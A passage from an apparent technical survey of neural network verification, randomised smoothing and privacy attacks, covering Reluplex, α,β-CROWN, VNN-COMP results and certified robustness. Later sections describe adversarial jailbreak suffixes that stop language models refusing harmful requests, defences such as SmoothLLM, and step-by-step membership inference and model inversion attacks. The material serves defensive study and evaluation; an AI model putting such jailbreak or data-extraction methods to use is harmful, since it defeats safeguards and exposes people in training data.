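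The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, although a network's inputs can be any number in between. The paper adds extra ReLUs to rule out those other values, but as printed they still allow an input of 0.5. The argument is easy to repair by requiring ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to equal ½. This sum is the distance from x to ½, so for x between 0 and 1 it equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. A particular network and a particular question may be much easier, and the practical methods depend on this.

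### One small network, three methods

Consider a network that takes one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that it stays below 1.5.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. The total entering each ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated, as if x could be 1 for one of them and −1 for the other.

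A better method puts a straight line above each ReLU. For totals between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, which is the line joining its values at the two ends. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives:

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The output is at most 1, so the proof succeeds. It works because the lines still contain x, and the two x terms cancel.

Splitting gives the same answer by dividing the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

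All three methods are sound, meaning that they never approve a false claim, such as that the output stays below 0.9. Interval bounds are not complete, since they failed to prove a true claim. Straight-line bounds are not complete either. For example, two separate units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, for x between −1 and 1. An upper bound on this needs a line above the first ReLU and a line below the second. The line below can be αx for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best choice, ½, gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½. The method therefore can't prove that the output stays below 0.4, though splitting on the sign of x shows that it is 0.

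Splitting on every ReLU is complete because each case is a weighted sum that linear programming can settle exactly, but the number of cases can make it slow. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, combines bounds with splitting. Its makers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it always reaches a true or false result on ReLU networks "given enough time". Users rarely have that much time, so even a complete verifier often ends without an answer.

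### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex got much further by splitting only when it had to. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, and it works by searching for a counterexample:

1. Reverse the property. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, look for a permitted input that makes it 1.5 or more.
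2. Give each ReLU two variables, one for the total going in and one for the value coming out. Write the network's sums as equations, and start with every variable at 0.
3. If a variable is outside its permitted range, move it back and adjust others so that the equations still hold.
4. If a ReLU's two variables don't match, change one of them.
5. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.
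6. Stop when everything fits, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues demonstrated this on the same small network, looking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a network output of at least 0.5. The network's output starts at 0, which is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The sum then requires the first ReLU's output to be 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as it should. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex did not have to split any ReLU into separate cases.

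It also narrows the range of each variable as it goes. A ReLU whose incoming total can only lie between 2 and 5 must be active, so it needs no split. On the larger networks below, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined whether each of the others was active.

Those networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid another aircraft. Developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too big for certified aircraft hardware, and wanted to replace it with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five measurements: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier version of the system had gone through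 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't cover every possible case.

Aircraft collision-avoidance networks are a good subject for proof because their inputs are a handful of physical measurements, which are easy to specify, unlike a pedestrian in a photograph. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. One property was that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex proved 130 of the cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5.

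Proof times varied widely, and the longest single proof took 50 hours. Two properties required that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder was straight ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took about 5 and 11 minutes per network. A property about distant, slow intruders took an average of 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks and timed out on another four. On eight simple questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight within 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three.

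Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same rule, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is far away. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which the checkers later judged acceptable, so the specification was wrong in those cases. The other counterexample, for property 8, was a real error. If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat it or report that the conflict is over. After 11 hours Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a similar discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

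By 2026 the problem had become routine. *VNN-COMP*, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, includes 186 questions about these networks, including the property that Reluplex could not settle for one network in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three verifiers answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

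### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best verifiers now compute bounds first and split afterwards. A team led from the University of Illinois developed the leading one, α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in both 2025 and 2026.

It begins by finding a range for the total entering each ReLU. Where the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU behaves like a weighted sum and needs no approximation. For a range from l to u that includes 0, it uses two lines:

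αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The program starts at the output and works back layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a bound in terms of the network's inputs. Terms can cancel, as x did in the small network. The bound is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its largest value within distance r of a photograph is easy to compute.

The slope α affects how tight the bound is. Suppose a total ranges from −3 to 1. The area between the two lines is 2 with α = 0 and 6 with α = 1, so simply minimizing this area would give α = 0. But the best slope for one unit may not be best for the final output, so the program adjusts all the slopes together by following a gradient, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a bad choice can waste time or leave a property unproved, but it can't lead the program to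 prove a false one.

If the bound is still too loose, the program uses a method called branch and bound. It splits one of the uncertain ReLUs into its active and inactive cases and computes new bounds for each. It discards every case in which the bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others. The β in the name refers to a way of including the information from each split in the bounds, which lets the program use fast calculations on graphics processors throughout.

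Competitors often run an attack such as PGD as well, because one successful attack immediately disproves the property. One entrant in 2026, SuperSimple, used only PGD and CROWN's bounds, without splitting. It answered 1,551 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Its maker wrote it partly to find out how much a user could verify without specialist skills or much computing power.

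### Training networks that are easier to certify

Verification is easier if the designers train the network to be verifiable. Adversarial training lowers only PGD's estimate of the worst loss. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University used straight-line bounds to compute an upper limit on the worst loss, and trained the weights to lower that limit instead. When the limit is low enough for a given photograph, no permitted change can alter the label.

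Interval bound propagation does the same with intervals, which take little more work to compute than running the network. Intervals failed on the small network, but their looseness depends on the weights, and training can steer towards weights for which they are reasonably tight. Training on the interval bound alone restricts the network heavily, so recent methods mix it with ordinary adversarial training.

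Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers of VNN-COMP, trained six networks in this mixed way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Four classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and two classify images from TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Here r is on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Images | r | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
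|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved that no change within radius r alters the label. At r = 8, the highest certified accuracy is 35 per cent. The best adversarially trained models score about 75 per cent against attacks at that radius.

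A network's true accuracy against the worst permitted changes is at least its certified score and at most its score under attack. A better verifier can only raise the certified score. The wide CIFAR-10 network at r = 2 looks worse than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of its images. Its true accuracy is between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent, so it may be the more robust of the two.

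At r = 8, the certified networks misclassify more than four in ten unaltered images, which is too many for most uses. At r = 2 they lose less accuracy, and a company might accept that loss where an attacker can make only very faint changes.

### The 2026 contest, and verifiers that get it wrong

VNN-COMP gives every verifier hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each question. A right answer earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the main part with 2,344 points, and a newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

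α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and the largest network in the contest. This is less of an advance in scale than it may seem, because each property concerns one photograph, and some let the attacker change only one pixel. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many ReLUs the permitted changes can switch on or off, and a tiny change to one pixel may switch very few.

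Two small vision transformers were much harder to verify. Transformers are the type of network behind chatbots, and these two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They have two and three layers and at most 76,000 weights; VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many. The contest used 200 photographs at r = 1, often written as 1/255, after removing the easiest cases and those that PGD could attack. With 100 seconds for each photograph, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of them. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

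Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. I would not rely on that result, because the organisers had removed the photographs with known attacks, leaving almost nothing that could expose a false proof, a limitation stated in the benchmark's description. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and it solved only a quarter of the questions on one set of larger image networks, where α,β-CROWN solved 80 per cent.

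Nobody knows the right answer to most contest questions in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. If every verifier wrongly reports a proof, the mistake goes unnoticed. Some benchmarks are therefore built so that the answers are known. One consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, half of which have a solution, much as in the NP-completeness argument. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on it. Another, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, hides counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake of the contest on that benchmark.

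In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong, either a false result or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers, nnenum 58 and Agate 955. Agate's developer blamed its total partly on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Verifiers are complicated programs, so their code can have bugs even when the theory behind them is sound.

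Rounding causes a subtler problem, since most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact. Neural networks commonly use numbers with about seven significant digits. At that precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that add up the same network's values in a different order can therefore get slightly different results, which can change the answer near the boundary between two labels. PyRAT can allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

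The contest's earlier rules made the problem worse by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the constraints. One verifier could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser version, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against a rival's proof.

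A better protection would be for verifiers to write out proofs that a small, separate program could check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017. Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a longer-term goal, although research on it is growing.

### Transformers and language models

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which multiplies a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to get a score. The head converts the scores into proportions with the softmax formula and uses them to take a weighted average of another set of vectors, the "values". A change to the input can alter the queries, keys and values all at once, so a verifier has to bound products in which both factors vary.

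Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two flat surfaces lie above their product:

qk ≤ q − k + 1  and  qk ≤ k − q + 1

If q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1. The surface on the left gives 3, which is useless, and the one on the right gives exactly −1. With the values swapped, the left one is exact. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the leading earlier method always used the same surface. Their tool mixes the two and adjusts the mixture the way α,β-CROWN adjusts its slopes. They tested it on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, letting the attacker alter the vector of one word. On six-layer models, the largest radius the tool could prove was up to 3.6 times as large as before.

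The bounds on the softmax step can also be tightened. If a verifier has only the range of each score, the worst case puts every score at either the minimum or maximum of its range. With 128 tokens there are 2¹²⁸ such combinations, but Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that checking 129 is enough once the tokens are sorted by how much each contributes to the result. On a small model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, their method certified 77.8 per cent of correctly classified images at r = 0.03, compared with 20.3 per cent for standard CROWN. For a model that recognises all ten digits, the rate rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent.

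Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, traced the remaining difficulty to the products of queries and keys. A computer can quickly find a head's exact worst case when the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, when the query can vary along with the keys. Ataei's bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, they cover one head at a time, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads with other layers in between. Verifiers for transformers have also had no guaranteed limit on how loose their bounds can be, so a failed proof may mean that the model is fragile or only that the method is weak.

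*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to checking a whole language model. It tested whether tiny changes to the token vectors could alter the next token GPT-2 chooses. The method relies on estimates multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of samples at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed every known error but cut the share certified to 40 per cent. Because the factor was chosen by looking at errors, the certificates are evidence of robustness, not proofs.

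GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. Small language models today have a few billion, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. It can also take inputs thousands of tokens long. No verifier can handle anything close to this scale, and for large networks the usable guarantees are statistical.

Trying every possible text isn't feasible either. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ texts of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes approximating a transformer with a simpler machine that has a limited number of states, for which verification methods already exist. The construction covers a one-layer transformer and must be followed by a statistical test of how closely the machine matches the transformer.

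A more practical approach is to verify a small filter that stands in front of a language model. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses two classifiers with 128 ReLUs each. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting points. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662, though a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The proofs don't cover the model that produces the 30 numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

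### What a local robustness proof leaves out

A local proof covers only one input, so the certified accuracies in the table do not guarantee anything about a customer's new photograph. A company could run a verifier on each photograph as it arrives, but some would take more than 1,000 seconds. It could instead use only fast bounds and reject any photograph they fail to certify, but it would then refuse many good photographs from honest customers.

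A useful classifier also cannot be robust at every possible input. If someone changes a photograph of a ship into one of a truck in thousands of tiny steps, the label has to change at some step, even though the pictures just before and after it are almost identical. We can only require robustness on the inputs that matter, which again raises the problem of specifying them.

Katz and colleagues considered a global version that avoids this contradiction. It limits how much the network's scores can differ between any two nearby inputs, rather than requiring the same label. The verifier has to examine two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and cover the whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks. Even for a local proof, the time needed rises steeply with the radius. For one input to an aircraft network, Reluplex needed 6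 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and more than four hours at 0.1.

A proof also covers only the inputs inside its ball. If r = 8, it does not cover changing one pixel by 9, rotating the picture, or photographing the object from another angle. The proof guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same within the ball, but the answer can still be wrong, as when the classifier labels a ship a truck.

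Some researchers write specifications that more closely reflect physical changes. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests whether a robot's classifier will still recognise an object after the camera moves about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved that it would in 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6.

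## Statistical certificates of robustness

Exact verifiers are limited to fairly small networks because they have to follow the arithmetic inside. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. It adds noise to an input many times, takes the network's most common answer, and uses how often that answer appears to calculate a radius within which an attacker cannot change it. This guarantee has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

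### Why a majority gives a radius

A smoothed classifier gives a photograph the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of it. Each noisy copy is the photograph with a random amount added to every pixel value. These amounts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, called the noise level. Pixel values in this section run from 0 to 1, so one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale is 1/255.

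Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard theorem. Suppose the original classifier gives the most common label with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every altered photograph within an ℓ2 distance of:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28. With a noise level of 0.5 and p at least 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

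The proof, for a photograph of a ship with these numbers, runs as follows:

1. Let the attacker move the photograph by a distance d. The noisy copies form the same cloud as before, shifted by d.
2. We know only that the classifier answers "ship" on at least 90 per cent of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers that fit this fact, consider the one that answers "ship" least often on the shifted cloud.
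3. This classifier can give other answers on only 10 per cent of the original cloud. They do the most damage at points that are much more common in the shifted cloud than in the original, which are the points farthest along the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack and answers "ship" on the near side.
4. Along the direction of the attack, the noise is an ordinary bell curve. Since 90 per cent of the original cloud is on the near side, the boundary is 0.64 from the original photograph.
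5. If d is less than 0.64, the centre of the shifted cloud is still on the near side, and so is more than half of the cloud. The majority answer is still "ship".

If d is 0.3, for example, the worst classifier that fits the known fact still labels 75 per cent of the noisy copies "ship". Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the theorem holds for a network of any size or design.

A fuller version of the theorem also uses q, an upper limit on the probability of any other label:

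R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

With p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and the same noise, this formula gives 0.38, while the simpler one gives 0.13. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p and q alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same p and q would give a different majority answer.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

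1. Make 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. Reusing the old ones would favour a label that had won by luck.
3. Compute a lower limit for p, using a method that gives too high a limit at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise give no answer.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "ship", the limit is about 0.90 and the radius is again 0.64.

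Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. If the true probability is p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. For n = 100,000, this falls to 0.001 when p is about 0.99993, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 failed attacks on a chatbot, that is the highest lower limit on p that a unanimous vote can support. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the radius can't exceed 3.8 times the noise level, even if the classifier gives every picture the same label. Using ten times as many copies would raise this cap only to 4.3. To certify a much larger radius, the operator has to add more noise, which makes the photograph harder to recognise.

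The 1-in-1,000 chance of error applies to each photograph separately, so an operator who certifies 50,000 of them could expect as many as 50 wrong certificates.

### Results on ImageNet

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked at full resolution on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues had to train their network on noisy photographs, because a network trained only on clean ones classifies noisy copies poorly.

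Later researchers removed the noise before classifying the images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) describes a system that passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as one classifier. The system certified 71.1 per cent of photographs at a radius of 0.5. It correctly labelled 82.8 per cent of unaltered photographs, compared with 88.6 per cent for the classifier without smoothing.

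The diffusion model sometimes misjudges the noise and produces a clean picture of slightly the wrong thing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the worst misjudgements, much as PGD searches for adversarial examples, and trained the classifier on the results. This set a new record:

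| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Accuracy on unaltered images, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 | Accuracy on unaltered images, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so each could be off by about nine points. The 2019 paper's 57 per cent at radius 2 is probably a misprint, because it belongs to a noise level of 0.5, which can't certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 copies. The noise level used for radius 3 gave 44 per cent.

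Raising the noise level can allow certification at larger radii, but it lowers accuracy. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested one system at two noise levels. At 0.5 it labelled 74.4 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly but certified none at radius 2. At 1.0 it labelled 56 per cent correctly and certified 24 per cent at radius 2. They used a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each photograph. Because an attacker might try to change that choice, it needs its own certificate, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On the small CIFAR-10 images, this method took about 60 per cent more computing and gave good results at both small and large radii.

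A different kind of certificate comes from building a network whose scores change no faster than its input does. It needs only one run and has no chance of error from sampling. If the top score is 5 and the next is 3, no change to the input shorter than 2/√2, or 1.41, can reverse their order. The largest such network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion weights. It certified 22.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs at radius 1 and labelled 41 per cent of unaltered ones correctly, so smoothing is still far more accurate.

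### What the certificates cost

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate the 50,000 photographs in the standard test set would take more than 1,500 hours, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. Giving a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the system declined to answer for 12 per cent of photographs.

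An attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's label within the certified radius, but can carefully alter a photograph so that the votes split almost evenly, and the system will then often give no answer. For a car approaching a stop sign, that could be nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

Faster methods usually add assumptions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the thousands of runs with a calculation that treats most of the network as a straight-line function near the input. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certificate's reliability now depends on the accuracy of the approximation. *RRISE* trains another network to predict the votes and calibrates it once on sample images. Guarantees from this type of calibration hold on average for inputs like the samples, but an attacker can send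 different ones.

### Small changes to many pixels

The certificate covers only changes within a ball in ℓ2 distance. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps. It does not cover even a tiny change to a whole photograph. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, and changing every one by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of 1.52.

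Most of the image research uses an attack with r = 8 on every number, which corresponds to a distance of about 12. Certifying that distance would take a noise level of at least 3.2, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that at a noise level of 2, none of the methods tested labelled more than 48 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

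The problem is less severe for small images. On CIFAR-10, r = 8 is an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, while the best network in the exact verification tests reached 35 per cent at r = 8. The smoothing certificate also covers many changes that the exact one does not, such as a large change to a single pixel. But it gives a much weaker guarantee to a user who cares only about faint changes across the whole image.

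The difference between two ways of measuring distance is easy to miss when results use the same number for both. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks that change each feature of the network traffic by up to 0.05 with certificates for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. It notes that the two cover different sets of attacks, so the comparison is only a consistency check.

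### Sentences have no obvious distance

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains why smoothing doesn't carry over directly to text. A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, and adding 0.5 to a token's number doesn't produce a slightly different word. One can count changed words instead, but that doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. "Send the money" and "Don't send the money" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two sentences with the same meaning may share no words.

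SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, adds noise by changing characters at random. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how it makes several copies of a request, alters each one, and combines the model's answers. It mainly targeted suffixes, strings of characters that an attacker's program adds to a harmful request to stop the model refusing it.

The original certificate assumed that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) requires only that the suffix fail with a certain probability, which the defender estimates from known attacks. Suppose each altered copy has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the jailbreak. With nine copies and a majority vote, the defence then works 98 per cent of the time. If an attacker finds a jailbreak that each copy stops only 30 per cent of the time, the defence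 works 10 per cent of the time. The certificate is valid only for suffixes at least as fragile as the known ones, and a new attacker may not use such a suffix.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Other researchers estimate how often a model misbehaves on prompts drawn at random from a specified distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying these distributions. To test long conversations, for example, the programmer creates a graph of harmful questions, linking any two that are close in meaning, and each random path through the graph becomes a conversation. The program runs many of these conversations, counts those in which the model gives a harmful answer, and calculates a range that contains the true rate with, say, 95 per cent confidence.

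In their tests, Qwen-VL, which answers questions about images, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time in scenes with a right turn in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information when given adversarial prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts in a similar way and computes exact bounds on what the model may answer to each one. For each of five models, it classed at least 42 per cent of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test as risky.

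Attackers do not have to draw their prompts from these distributions. This matters less when the certificate gives a high failure rate, because an attacker could sample prompts the same way and do at least as well. A low failure rate is less reassuring, because a random sample can easily miss a rare prompt that works every time, just as 300 ordinary requests would miss the one in cipher.

Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts, so practical guarantees have to be statistical. Their argument supports using such certificates to compare models or estimate how ordinary users will fare, but not to rule out an attack.

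### Certificates for one prompt, and for the judges

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt only very rarely. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of such an answer. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, because harmful answers are so rare that none turns up. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful answers and corrects the calculation for the steering, which raises the lower bound while keeping it valid. The guarantee covers the model's randomness for that prompt and those settings, not other prompts an attacker might choose.

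Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, replaced sampling with an exact calculation over the model's most likely continuations. Keeping enough tokens at each step to cover 90 per cent of the probability, for example, can leave only 35 per cent covered after ten tokens. The researchers did not model an attacker, and they found that swapping a word for a synonym could change the results considerably.

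The automatic judges that score a model's answers can also have certificates. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives guarantees about their performance on new cases from a fixed distribution. That distribution can include jailbreaks, which make up one of the paper's test sets. If the developer changes the model being judged, its settings or the mix of prompts, the guarantee no longer applies. Recalculating it takes one pass over labelled examples from the new distribution. When attackers invent a new kind of jailbreak, someone has to notice it and collect examples before a new certificate can cover it.

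## Differential privacy and leaks from trained models

A robustness certificate shows that an attacker can't easily change a model's answers. It doesn't protect the privacy of people in the training data, because an attacker can learn about them from correct answers.

### Faces, shopping records and card numbers

In 2015 Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart used model inversion to recover pictures of people's faces from a facial recognition system. Such a system takes a photograph and returns a confidence score for each person it covers. To get a picture of Anna, the attacker makes small changes to an arbitrary image, keeping those that raise Anna's score, until the score stops rising. The search resembles PGD without a limit on how far the image can move. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, point out that the result is something like an average of the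 training photographs, not one of them. But if every photograph in Anna's category shows Anna, an average is enough to recognise her.

Membership inference answers a narrower question, which is whether one particular record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, turned that difference into an attack:

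1. Collect or invent records like those the target model trained on. One way of inventing them needs only the target itself. The attacker starts with a random record, alters it, and keeps the alterations that make the target more confident about its category.
2. Train several "shadow models" on these records, if possible with the same commercial service that the target's owner used. The attacker knows which records went into each one.
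3. Run records through the shadow models and label each set of confidence scores "in" or "out".
4. Train another classifier to tell the two kinds of scores apart.
5. Send the target the record in question and give its scores to that classifier.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy was 94 per cent against Google's models and 74 per cent against Amazon's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using only invented records, it still reached 90 per cent against Google's. It exceeded 70 per cent on hospital discharge records from Texas, a result that matters more because being in a hospital's data is itself sensitive. *ML-Leaks* (2018) describes a simpler version that needs only one shadow model and no knowledge of the target's structure.

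The strongest attacks require training many models for comparison, which takes a lot of computing power when the target is a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such attacks on models with 10 million to a billion weights. The attacks had limited success in practical settings, ranking a random training text above a random text from outside the training data less than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

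Models that generate text can reveal their training records. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model with about 600,000 weights on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they had added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". They then computed the probability the model gave this sentence with each of the billion possible numbers. The planted number was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the next, 281265117.

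They measure this kind of memorisation as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

A number that ranks first out of a billion has an exposure of about 30, and one that ranks thousandth has an exposure of about 20. In tests, extraction always succeeded when the secret's exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

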